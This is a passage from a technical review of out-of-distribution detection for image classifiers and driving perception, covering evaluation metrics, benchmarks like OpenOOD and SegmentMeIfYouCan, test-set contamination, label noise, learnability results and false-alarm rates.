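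AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare OOD inputs are. If familiar inputs in the hand-worked example were 100 times as common, with the same scores, AUROC would still be 0.83. AUPR with OOD as the positive class would fall from 0.81 to 0.35, because there would be more false alarms for each correct detection. This is why Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUPR as well. But a benchmark's AUPR depends on its own mix of inputs, which often has as many OOD images as familiar ones. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs causes about 50 false alarms per OOD input, however high the AUROC.

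Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object that two detectors can both rank every pair correctly even though one leaves a wide gap between familiar and unfamiliar scores and the other almost none. With the narrow gap, a slightly misplaced threshold misclassifies many inputs. They propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which penalises a narrow gap. It requires scores from 0 to 1, with 1 for the most unfamiliar. One curve shows the share of familiar inputs rejected at each threshold, and another shows the share of OOD inputs accepted. AUTC is the average of the areas under the two curves, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 means no separation.

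These areas have a simple form. The area under the first curve equals the average score of the familiar inputs, and the area under the second equals 1 minus the average score of the OOD inputs. Therefore

AUTC = ½ · (1 + average familiar score − average OOD score).

AUTC thus depends only on two averages, which is a serious weakness. If all familiar inputs score 0.45 and all OOD inputs score 0.55, a threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes, yet AUTC is 0.45, nearly as bad as guessing. AUTC is an excellent 0.05 if all familiar inputs and a tenth of OOD inputs score 0 while the other OOD inputs score 1, even though no threshold can catch that tenth without rejecting every input.

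Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC changes when the score scale is stretched or squeezed, that it weights both kinds of error equally, and that it should be used alongside a fixed-threshold measure. Energy and Mahalanobis scores don't naturally range from 0 to 1, so their AUTC would depend on the rescaling method.

The paper's advice on thresholds is more useful than its new measure. Benchmarks usually treat each OOD dataset as a separate task, so the threshold may differ between datasets, but a deployed system needs one threshold for all inputs. With a single threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN missed 4% of the images in a set of everyday objects, 11% in a set of scenes and 51% in a set of house numbers. Another detector, SNGP, missed 14%, 5% and 5% respectively. ODIN's AUROC on house numbers was 89.9%, which gives little indication that it would miss about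 half of them.

### OpenOOD v1.5 and the missing winner

Before OpenOOD, researchers chose their own OOD datasets, and some tuned their detectors on the same images they used for testing. Zhang and colleagues standardized the datasets and separated those used for tuning from those used for testing. The in-distribution data are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet or a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Each is paired with near-OOD test sets, which are hard to distinguish from it, and far-OOD test sets, which are easier. For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images, and NINCO, with 5,879. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Developers may tune settings only on separate validation images, and any outlier images used in training must not share classes with the OOD test sets.

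"Near" has no fixed meaning outside this protocol. *MM++* puts NINCO in the far group and includes in its near group corrupted and artistic pictures of ImageNet's own classes, which OpenOOD treats as in-distribution.

OpenOOD's main result is that no method wins on every benchmark. These are the AUROCs on near and far sets:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
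|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | not tested | not tested |

ASH sets most of the values in a late layer to zero and simplifies the rest before computing the logits. It was the best of these detectors on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis detector's results depend heavily on the protocol. In 2018, Lee and colleagues combined distances from several layers, using weights fitted on validation samples, and detected 96% of house-number images while accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 images. In OpenOOD, the multi-layer version scored 49.7% on ImageNet's near sets, no better than guessing.

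Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" test, which adds blurred, restyled and resampled pictures of known classes to the in-distribution images. Most detectors' near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than ten points, with softmax falling from 76.0% to 60.8%. The detectors tend to flag a blurry dog as if it were an unknown animal. Zhang and colleagues count this as a mistake because a person would still label the dog correctly. A safety engineer may disagree, since the network's accuracy on this mixture was only 54%. An alarm about a foggy street can be right even when everything in it is familiar, but the full-spectrum score would count it as an error.

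### Results from 2025 and 2026

Lee and Kang ran detectors that need no OOD data on OpenOOD's ImageNet test sets and averaged the results over their 11 networks. FPR95 here is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts as in-distribution.

| Detector | Near AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far AUROC | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.2% | 73.2% | 85.2% | 53.6% |
| Energy | 71.8% | 73.4% | 78.5% | 56.7% |
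| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 76.9% | 89.7% | 44.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 79.9% | 64.0% | 92.3% | 34.4% |
| VarRatio | 82.0% | 60.4% | 93.8% | 29.5% |

VarRatio has the best results throughout this table but still accepts 60% of near-OOD images. It also does not lead on every benchmark. On CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets, it scored 76.5%, below softmax's 78.1%.

A stronger network helps a great deal. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a network with 305 million parameters and extensive pre-training, and report the best result for each test set:

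| Test set | OOD group | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | Near | 96.7% | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | Near | 92.7% | 33.1% |
| iNaturalist | Far | 99.8% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 98.8% | 5.8% |
| Textures | Far | 94.1% | 21.2% |

In 2023, the best near-OOD average in OpenOOD was 82.2%, while EVA02-L averages 94.7% on two near sets. Most of the progress seems to come from the networks rather than the scoring formulas. Mahalanobis++ had already reached an FPR95 of 18.4% on NINCO in 2025 with another large network. OpenOOD sorted the sets into near and far by how hard they were for detectors at the time, but NINCO, a near set, is now easier than Textures, a far set.

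These figures are optimistic because they use the best detector for each test set, chosen after seeing the results, whereas a developer has to choose one detector in advance. ViM, which combines logits with features, was best on SSB-hard and iNaturalist, and Mahalanobis++ was best on the other three. Pre-training also complicates the SSB-hard result, because that test set's classes come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that was part of EVA02-L's training. The network has therefore probably seen labelled examples of classes that are supposed to be unfamiliar. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing 56 versions of one network, all trained only on ImageNet.

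Vision-language detectors are competitive on only some datasets. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 96.7% on Textures, higher than EVA02-L's best, but only 84.2% on NINCO.

### Learning the dataset instead of unfamiliarity

Detectors fitted on OOD examples can reach much higher scores than these, and Lee and Kang show why developers should distrust them. The usual check fits a detector on half of an OOD dataset and tests it on the other half. Lee and Kang compared this with fitting on the other OOD datasets and testing on one that the detector had never seen. For a linear score over all of a network's features, the results were:

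| In-distribution data | Measure | Same OOD dataset | Unseen OOD dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AUROC | 98.9% | 91.7% |
| ImageNet | FPR95 | 5.0% | 35.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 94.5% | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 26.2% | 79.8% |

On CIFAR-100, the fitted score did worse on unseen datasets than VarRatio, which reached 80.8% without fitting. The fitted detector had largely learned what one collection of images looks like, for example that house numbers are unfamiliar, which is little help in recognizing other unfamiliar inputs. Tuning a single constant on OpenOOD's validation images did not inflate results in this way, so that part of the protocol is sound.

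A team that fits its pedestrian network's OOD detector on pictures of scooter riders should therefore test it on something else, such as horse riders or people in costumes. The choice of test images can matter more than the choice of OOD detector. With the best of the 21 detectors for each image set, EVA02-L accepted 17% of the OOD images in NINCO as in-distribution, and 65% of Rozumnyi and colleagues' 655 photographs.

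## Choosing the inputs a detector is tested on

An OOD detector's score depends at least as much on the test images as on the detector. Across the 56 networks in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the kind of OOD image accounts for 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than any other factor.

### Near and far

On ImageNet, softmax's AUROC is 9 points lower on OpenOOD's near sets than on its far sets, and ASH's is 18 points lower. Part of this gap arises because Zhang and colleagues put the harder ImageNet sets in the near group. They grouped the CIFAR-100 sets by content instead, and some detectors score higher on the near sets there. Softmax scores 80.3% on the near sets, which contain small photographs of other objects and animals, and 77.8% on the far sets, which include handwritten digits and house numbers. How different two images look to a person is evidently a poor guide to how easily a detector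 separates them.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) used distances between CLIP features, rather than human judgement, to decide how far each test set is from the training set. By this measure, house numbers are only moderately far from CIFAR-10 but are the farthest set from Tiny ImageNet, another collection of small photographs. Whether a test set counts as far therefore depends on the training set and on how distance is measured.

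Two image collections also differ in cameras, cropping and picture quality, and a detector can use these differences to tell the collections apart without reacting to the new objects. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a test called ImageNet-X that removes these differences. They sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 558 groups of closely related classes, then split the groups' members into 500 known and 500 unknown classes. For example, Dalmatians are a known class and Great Pyrenees dogs are an unknown one.

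They also made a test from photographs by automatic wildlife cameras, with half of the animal species as the known classes. These are the AUROCs of four of the nine CLIP-based detectors they tried:

| Detector | Usual far sets | Usual near sets | ImageNet-X | Wildlife cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 63.7% | 74.3% | 76.4% |
| NegLabel | 94.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 78.7% |
| CLIPN | 93.8% | 82.5% | 77.1% | 61.6% |
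| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 76.9% | 81.0% | 57.6% |

All four detectors score within about four points of each other on the usual far out-of-distribution sets. NegPrompt, which learns its negative phrases from 16 images per known class, came first of the nine detectors on ImageNet-X and last on the wildlife photographs. NegLabel came eighth on ImageNet-X and first on the wildlife photographs. No detector got above 57% on a similar test with satellite images, so all were close to guessing.

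The wildlife scores should be read with some caution. Without extra training, CLIP identifies the correct species in only 8% to 15% of the known-class photographs, so it is very unlikely to be detecting that a species is new. The unknown half also includes photographs without animals, which might account for much of a detector's score.

### Known objects among the unknown ones

An OOD image should contain none of the known classes, not even in the background. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of the popular OOD sets for ImageNet and found that many fail this requirement. Some whole categories overlap, such as "hayfield" in a set of places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the known object is there by accident, as when a photograph of a table knife also shows a plate, or a picture of stripes shows a zebra.

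The table compares their counts with the best FPR95 that Rozumnyi and colleagues obtained with EVA02-L:

| OOD set | Images that contain a known object | Images EVA02-L accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 1.2% |

A perfect detector by Bitterwolf and colleagues' definition would accept about 95% of the images with a known object and none of the others. Its FPR95 on Places would be about 57%, more than twice EVA02-L's. EVA02-L must therefore reject many images that contain a known object, probably because the object is small or in the background. Rejecting them may even be sensible for a network that gives one label per image, but then a lower FPR95 on Places no longer shows that a detector is better at its stated task.

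Contamination also lowers the scores of better networks. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a vision transformer recognises a pole beside a desert road. Poles are an ImageNet class, but the benchmark counts the network's confidence as a mistake. An older network misses the pole, and the benchmark counts its low confidence as correct. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from a dataset of plant and animal species, FPR95 fell by about 26 points for softmax and 33 for the Mahalanobis detector, so contamination had made the difference between the two look smaller.

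They inspected every image themselves for NINCO, their own set of 64 classes. Some decisions took research. For example, they kept northern elephant seals after establishing, partly from the lack of visible ears, that these are not sea lions.

Rozumnyi and colleagues did the reverse, looking for unknown objects among ImageNet's supposedly known ones. An earlier project had failed to assign 2,597 of the 50,000 validation images to any class. Two annotators, with a third for disputes, judged 655 of these to be OOD, found a known object in 962, and could not decide on 980. The earlier project had explicitly marked 474 images as showing no ImageNet class, but 197 of those did show one. If trained people disagree this often about single photographs, a developer should expect some errors in any OOD set of street scenes, where a pedestrian in the background is enough to disqualify an image.

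Even a perfectly clean test set is not a random sample of the inputs a detector might meet. Nobody can draw at random from all of those inputs, so Bitterwolf and colleagues chose the 64 classes in NINCO by hand. The rule that 300 failure-free images support an error rate below 1% requires random draws from a slice, so it does not apply here. An FPR95 of 17% on NINCO holds only for that dataset, and the rate may be higher or lower on the inputs a car meets.

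### Tuning on data like the test

Many detectors have settings that developers must choose using examples. In the first version of OpenOOD, the outliers supplied for training shared classes with the OOD test images, which turned detection into ordinary classification of known categories. Version 1.5 uses different classes for the training outliers and the OOD test images.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a group of medical benchmarks assembled from 14 data sets, provides a subtler case. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector, which had done no better than guessing on ImageNet's near sets, came first on OpenMIBOOD's near sets with an average AUROC of 96.1%, compared with 80.7% for the runner-up. But the OOD examples used to set the Mahalanobis detector's layer weights came from the same data sets as the test images, though the images themselves were different.

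In one benchmark, which used microscope images of tumour cells, the detector separated the training images almost perfectly from images of another cancer type in another species, taken with a different scanner at a different institution. It did much worse on a new cancer type when the scanner and institution were the same as in training, so apparently it had mostly learned to recognise scanners. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the benchmark's results may mislead. A team that photographs all its scooter riders with a new camera could get a similarly high score merely because the detector recognises the camera.

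### Whether fog should raise an alarm

Suppose the pedestrian detector enters light fog and still finds everyone. The full-spectrum test, in which Zhang and colleagues add altered images to the known ones, counts an OOD alarm in this case as a mistake. They also have a practical reason for this rule. Systems usually discard the network's answer after an alarm, so an OOD detector that reacts to every change of style wastes the network's ability to cope with such changes.

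MOS, a method that trains the network with groups of related classes, has the smallest drop on this test, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Training on distorted and mixed versions of the images also helps. One such method, AugMix, raised the AUROC of a feature-based detector called SHE from 61.2% to 69.7%.

Gutbrod and colleagues disagree with the scoring. They want the detector to report a change of scanner, because medical training data are scarce and a network may well fail on images from a new one. They also show a case where a strict division between new appearance and new content does not work. Their network learned to distinguish healthy people from Alzheimer's patients on magnetic resonance images of the brain. CT scans of the same patients have the same correct labels, so the strict rule would count them as familiar inputs in an unfamiliar style. But CT shows shrinkage of the brain less clearly,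 and nobody should expect the network to classify these scans correctly, so they put CT scans in the OOD group.

The formal definition that Zhang and colleagues propose has the same difficulty. A distribution is OOD under this definition if nearly all its images and labels fall where the training distribution has practically none. If the training data contain no heavily blurred pictures, a distribution of heavily blurred dog pictures is therefore OOD, although the full-spectrum test treats such pictures as familiar.

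There may be no natural border between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Anyone who labels these images as in or out of distribution has to choose a brightness step as the cutoff.

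Noda and colleagues improve on the full-spectrum test by applying the same kinds of change to known and unknown images, so that style no longer separates the two groups. All nine detectors scored between 3.7 and 7.3 points of AUROC lower than on ImageNet-X, and their order hardly changed. Noda and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on a few known images lose more than untrained ones, but the evidence for this is weak. The average losses were 5.9 and 5.3 points respectively, and an untrained detector had the largest loss.

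A developer with slice results can decide case by case which inputs the out-of-distribution detector should flag. If the pedestrian detector has an acceptable, well-measured error rate in light fog, the test should treat light fog as familiar and count an alarm there as a false alarm. The out-of-distribution detector should flag dense fog, because it is outside the operational design domain (ODD). It should also flag slices where the pedestrian detector performed poorly, at least until someone has fixed the network.

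### Accuracy is an unreliable guide

*One Model, Many Behaviors* tests an assumption many researchers have made, that a better classifier automatically improves OOD detection. It runs 21 detectors on each of 56 versions of ResNet-50, a common image network, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. The eight OOD sets include the usual near and far ones, handwritten digits, and synthetic patterns.

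Among networks no more accurate than the standard version (76.2%), detection improved with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Most of these networks had been trained to resist adversarial attacks. Such training lowers accuracy, so the trend may partly reflect the training. Among networks above 76.2%, the correlation was −0.08, which the study describes as a decline but is so small that it is better described as no relationship. Across all the networks, the correlation was 0.04.

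The proposed explanation is that modern recipes, such as training on blends of two images, raise accuracy but compress the features and narrow the range of the logits, so known and unknown images overlap more. Detectors that rely on particular patterns of activity degrade most. ASH, ReAct and SCALE, three detectors that modify the activations, did best or nearly best on the standard network, for which they were probably designed. SCALE still had the best average rank over all 56 networks, about fifth out of 21 detectors, but its results varied widely. GRAM, which compares correlations between features at several depths with those seen in training, had the second-best average rank and was much steadier.

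The pairing of detector and training method accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either alone. Retraining a network can therefore change which detector suits it, so a developer who retrains should test the detector again. This does not contradict the good results of EVA02-L, because that network is much larger and had extensive pre-training, whereas the 56 networks share one architecture and one data set.

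On the wildlife photographs, learning from 16 images per class raised CLIP's accuracy on known species from 8% to 41% at familiar camera sites, but detection of unknown images with the same scoring rule fell from 76.4% to 71.4%.

### Wrong labels in the training data

Benchmarks normally test detectors on networks trained with carefully checked labels, which few companies have. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) trained 396 classifiers on 22 sets of labels, some clean and some with real or artificial mistakes, and applied 20 detectors to each.

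When only 9% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC dropped by more than five points. The best result for softmax fell from 91.3% to 85.2%, and at 40% wrong labels it was 82.5%. GRAM fell from 94.5% to 89.5% and then to 88.6%. Labeling errors spread evenly across all images hurt detection more than the same number of real human errors, perhaps because real errors cluster on ambiguous images, where the network can learn to make less confident predictions. Stopping training early helped almost every detector.

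Detectors that measure distances between features performed best. But Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also found that GRAM and the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector worked well on only one of their three network architectures and often did worse than guessing on the other two.

They argue that the losses occur mainly because most detectors cannot tell an OOD image from a familiar image that the network gets wrong. When they compared OOD images only with misclassified familiar ones, softmax had a median AUROC of about 50%. A network trained on wrong labels makes more mistakes, so this weakness affects more images.

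### Rankings in medical images

OpenMIBOOD covers tumour cells, keyhole surgery and brain scans. Gutbrod and colleagues ran 24 detectors on it and compared the results with those on ImageNet. For the near sets, the order almost reverses:

| Detector | ImageNet, near AUROC | Medical average, near AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| Softmax | 76.0% | 53.2% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 48.8% |
| ViM | 72.1% | 80.7% |
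| Nearest neighbours | 71.1% | 71.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4% | 78.6% |

The surgical images show that a network can be more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. When the instrument-recognition network answered "grasper", its confidence averaged 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of unfamiliar robotic instruments. Detectors based on the network's output averaged an AUROC of 34% on this set, so they usually rated an unfamiliar instrument as more familiar than a familiar one.

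Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that feature distances work better here because medical images vary less and the networks have few classes, which may make each class more compact, but they leave the question open. If the number of classes matters, a pedestrian detector with two labels may be more like these networks than like an ImageNet classifier, and an ImageNet leaderboard would be a poor basis for choosing its out-of-distribution detector.

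### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers

Guérin and colleagues think that the whole field grades detectors against the wrong target. What matters for safety, they argue, is whether a monitor stops the network's wrong answers. They define the scope of a network *f* as

*D* = { *x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) },

where Ω(*x*) is the correct answer for input *x*. An ideal monitor accepts everything in *D* and rejects everything else. Whether *x* resembles the training data plays no part.

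Their brightness figures show how much the targets can differ. If the network were tested on 100 original images and 100 at the second brightness level, a perfect OOD detector, with an AUROC of 100%, would reject exactly the brightened ones. It would block about 20 wrong answers and 80 correct ones, and let through the six wrong answers on the original images.

Guérin and colleagues tested six detectors on 54 combinations of OOD set and network. They conclude that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that OOD results do not identify the detector that catches the most errors. They also found that fitting a detector without the misclassified training images improves it, since there is no reason to teach it that these images are safe. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set thresholds, also makes catching errors the target, partly because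 this avoids having to define "out-of-distribution".

The data from the 56 networks support the claim that the two tasks favour different detectors. Each column gives an AUROC for separating two groups of images:

| Detector | Correctly classified from OOD | Misclassified from OOD | Correctly classified from misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
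| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

GRAM does not detect the network's mistakes, so it is ideal for checking only whether an image is unfamiliar but does not help stop wrong answers on familiar images.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2023), Paul Jaeger and colleagues put all sources of failure in one test and grade every confidence score by how the error rate among accepted inputs changes as the system accepts more of them. According to Claros Olivares and Brockmeier's summary, plain softmax beat more sophisticated scores under most kinds of shift, except that OOD detectors did better on new classes that look very different from the known ones. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier found a similar pattern in their own comparison. Scores based on probabilities were best at finding misclassified familiar images, but under stronger shifts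 the best scores often used the geometry of the features.

There are good objections to this view. Every answer the network gives for an object outside its list of classes is wrong, so grading a detector on errors or on unfamiliarity gives the same result for those images, as Guérin and colleagues acknowledge. Grading on errors avoids the argument about which images count as unfamiliar, but developers still have to choose the test images. A monitor that catches most errors by day may catch few in fog, so the result depends on how much fog they include. A correct answer in unfamiliar conditions may also be luck. If the network finds one pedestrian in a sandstorm, its developers still don't know its error rate in sandstorms, and an alarm signals this to the car.

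Guérin later co-wrote *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which proposes separate monitors to detect departures from the ODD, inputs inside the ODD but unlike the training data, and signs that the network itself is failing. The paper's example is a network that finds the runway as an aircraft lands. Separate monitors seem right for the pedestrian detector too, provided that its developers evaluate each one on what it is meant to detect.

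### The objection to using the classifier at all

Yucen Lily Li and colleagues make a different criticism of OOD detectors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). A classifier learns features that help it distinguish its classes, so its uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose between them. Neither the features nor the uncertainty measures whether an image could have come from the training data. In their example, a network trained on cats and dogs confidently labels an aeroplane as one of the two because the image contains a feature that distinguishes them. A detector can also make the opposite error and flag a familiar but ambiguous animal because the network is uncertain about its class.

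The pedestrian detector might distinguish "cyclist" from "pedestrian" mostly by wheels at ground level. It would then confidently label a wheelchair user "cyclist", and the features for that person might lie in the middle of the cyclist cluster. Li and colleagues argue that larger networks, combinations of scores and training with outliers do not remove the mismatch. They add that models that estimate an image's probability have their own limitations.

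Several detectors in the surgical benchmark failed to detect smoke in the images, which fits this argument well. Gutbrod and colleagues think that the network hardly represents smoke because its task requires only information about the instruments. But if smoke in the background does not affect the network's output for the instruments, failing to flag it may do no harm.

Another reply is that detectors often work anyway, as EVA02-L did on the iNaturalist plants. Features from broad pre-training contain many distinctions that the final classes don't require, which is why vision-language models did so well once Rozumnyi and colleagues gave them the correct names of the unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues' argument shows that detectors aren't guaranteed to work, but only tests can show how often they fail.

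### What a detector can learn in principle

Zhen Fang and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) whether enough training data could ever guarantee good detection. Let π be the share of OOD inputs in operation. The risk of a rule *h* is

*R*(*h*) = (1 − π) · *R*ᵢₙ(*h*) + π · *R*ₒᵤₜ(*h*),

where *R*ᵢₙ is its error rate on in-distribution inputs, including those it wrongly rejects, and *R*ₒᵤₜ is the share of OOD inputs it accepts. The training data contain only in-distribution examples. Detection is learnable if some method gets as close as one likes to the lowest risk that any available rule can achieve, given enough data, whichever of the permitted distributions it faces.

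Without restrictions on the distributions, this is impossible. The simplest obstacle is overlap. Suppose a certain kind of image is equally common among in-distribution and OOD inputs. If π is 10%, nine out of ten such images are in-distribution and the best rule accepts them. If π is 90%, the best rule rejects them. The training data are the same in both cases, so every method gets at least one case wrong.

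Ruling out overlap between in-distribution and OOD inputs is not enough. Suppose each input is a single number, a rule can accept only one unbroken interval, and π is 50%. Half of the in-distribution inputs are at 0 and half are at 1. The OOD inputs are either all at 0.5 or all at 5, and we cannot tell which from the training data.

| Rule | Risk if OOD inputs are at 0.5 | Risk if OOD inputs are at 5 |
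|---|---|---|
| Accept everything from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Accept only 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Whichever rule the method chooses, its risk is 0.25 above the best in one of the two cases, and more training data does not help. Rules with two intervals would solve this example but fail on a similar one with more points. Fang and colleagues prove that the difficulty remains for any set of rules of limited complexity (finite VC dimension), if the rules can accept infinitely many inputs.

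They also prove that detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions, such as when in-distribution and OOD inputs don't overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the candidate rules are flexible enough to draw practically any border between the two. The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. If any image that never occurs in-distribution might be OOD, the only safe rule is to accept the images in the training set and reject all others, including every new photograph of a pedestrian. The guarantee then applies only once the training set contains nearly every image that the car will see.

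In another case, the in-distribution data are known to follow one of finitely many distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each of these distributions, a single rule is nearly optimal both on the in-distribution data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany them. The two-point example violates this condition because the best rule changes when the OOD inputs move from 5 to 0.5. A third result assumes that in-distribution and OOD inputs together fill a known region, with a density between fixed limits, and that some available rule of limited complexity separates them without error.

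The impossibility results allow for OOD inputs much harder to detect than most that a car will meet, so they don't show that existing detectors must fail on street scenes. But every guarantee requires an assumption about which OOD inputs can occur, and training data from familiar streets cannot confirm that assumption. A developer who tests on scooter riders, wheelchair users, loose animals and a dirty lens makes such an assumption by choosing those inputs, and the test result holds only for inputs like them.

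## Testing and tuning a detector in a working perception system

Most of the out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors described so far give one score to a whole image. A street scene can contain thirty familiar objects and one mattress, and the planning software can't locate the mattress from an alarm about the whole image. Vehicles therefore need a score for each pixel or bounding box.

### Scores for pixels

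A segmentation network computes logits for every pixel, so softmax and energy scores can measure how familiar each pixel is. Software marks the pixels that score below the threshold and joins neighbouring ones into regions. Pixels of objects the network never learned also get scores, but these can be too high if the network confidently labels a mattress, for example, as road.

Low scores also appear where everything is familiar, especially along the border between two classes, such as a coat and the wall behind it. Some newer networks assign classes to whole regions rather than to individual pixels. RbA ("rejected by all"), a method from 2023, treats a pixel as unfamiliar if it matches none of the known classes.

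Hermann Blum and colleagues introduced Fishyscapes, an early benchmark for this task, in 2019. One part pastes animals, furniture and other foreign objects into Cityscapes street scenes. Pasting gives exact labels, but an OOD detector may react to the pasted edges. Another part uses real photographs of small objects, such as crates, lying on the road. On these photographs, plain softmax detected unfamiliar pixels with an average precision of only about 2%. Random scores would do even worse, because the objects fill well under 1% of the image.

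SegmentMeIfYouCan, which Robin Chan and colleagues released in 2021, has two main test sets. The anomaly set consists of 100 web photographs with an unknown object anywhere in the scene. The obstacle set counts only the road ahead. FPR95 here is the share of ordinary pixels marked as unfamiliar when the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones:

| Method | Anomalies, average precision | Anomalies, FPR95 | Obstacles, average precision | Obstacles, FPR95 |
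|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 28% | 72% | 16% | 17% |
| Entropy training (2021) | 85% | 15% | 85% | 1% |
| RbA (2023) | 94% | 5% | 95% | 0.1% |

The two better methods used sample outliers from a general photo collection in training. The progress is large, but in a 1,280 × 720 pixel image, a detector with an FPR95 of 5% still marks about 46,000 ordinary pixels as unfamiliar.

Pixel counts also give more weight to close objects. With a typical camera (a focal length of 2,000 pixels), a crate 30 cm wide and high covers 3,600 pixels at 10 metres and 144 at 50 metres. An OOD detector that marks all of the near crate and none of the far one has found 96% of the unfamiliar pixels but only one of the two crates. The far crate is also the more useful one to detect because it leaves more time to react: a car at 60 km/h reaches it in three seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for the near one.

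SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also matches the marked regions with whole objects. On the anomaly set, the entropy-trained method had an average precision of 85% but an object-level F1 score of only about 29%. The object-level score is more relevant for a car that has to decide whether to brake.

### Scores for boxes

An object detection network generates many candidate boxes, discards those with low confidence and returns the rest. The usual OOD detector scores only the returned boxes. It can flag a scooter rider whom the pedestrian detector has boxed as a "pedestrian", but if the pedestrian detector draws no box around a wheelchair user in snow, the OOD detector has nothing to score and the car receives neither a detection nor an alarm.

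The standard benchmark for object detection does not measure this failure. It runs the network on images that supposedly contain no known objects, so every predicted box counts as a mistake, and measures how well the OOD scores separate these boxes from those on ordinary images. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that the calculation excludes images where the network predicts no box. These make up 59% of the images in one of the benchmark's test sets.

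Suppose a set like this has 100 images with one unknown object each, and the OOD detector flags 80% of the objects in the 41 images that have a box. The benchmark result is 80%, although the OOD detector flagged only about 33 of the 100 objects. The benchmark also doesn't check whether a box is in the right place, so a box around a patch of wall beside the unknown object counts.

Leaving an unknown object without a box isn't always a mistake. A network that detects people can correctly ignore a mattress, provided that another part of the car, such as the lidar software, keeps the car from hitting it.

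The test images have the same contamination problem as those for whole-image classification. Some images are treated as unfamiliar even though they show dining tables, a known class, because their labels list only the spoons, knives, glasses and food on the table. Changshun Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that up to 13% of the objects in widely used OOD test sets belong to known classes. *FindMeIfYouCan* calls for removing images that contain known-class objects and adds measures from the related field of open-set detection, which also score whether the network finds the unknown objects.

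Wu and colleagues also retrained object detectors to draw no box around synthetic lookalikes of known objects. In tests with BDD100k driving scenes, this removed 91% of a YOLO network's false boxes on unknown objects. Such training would help the pedestrian detector avoid false boxes on statues and shop-window dummies. It would be dangerous with scooter riders, because they would get no box and an OOD detector that relies on boxes could no longer flag them.

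### The number of false alarms

Suppose an OOD detector gives each camera frame one score, the camera delivers 10 frames a second, and the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary frames. An hour has 36,000 frames, so about 1,800 of them raise a false alarm, or one every two seconds. Suppose also that one frame in 10,000 is OOD and the detector catches 80% of these. It then catches about 2.9 of the 3.6 OOD frames in an average hour. The share of alarms that are real is

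π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*a*) = 0.00008 / (0.00008 + 0.049995) ≈ 0.16%,

where π is the share of OOD frames, *r* the share of them caught, and *a* the share of ordinary frames that raise an alarm.

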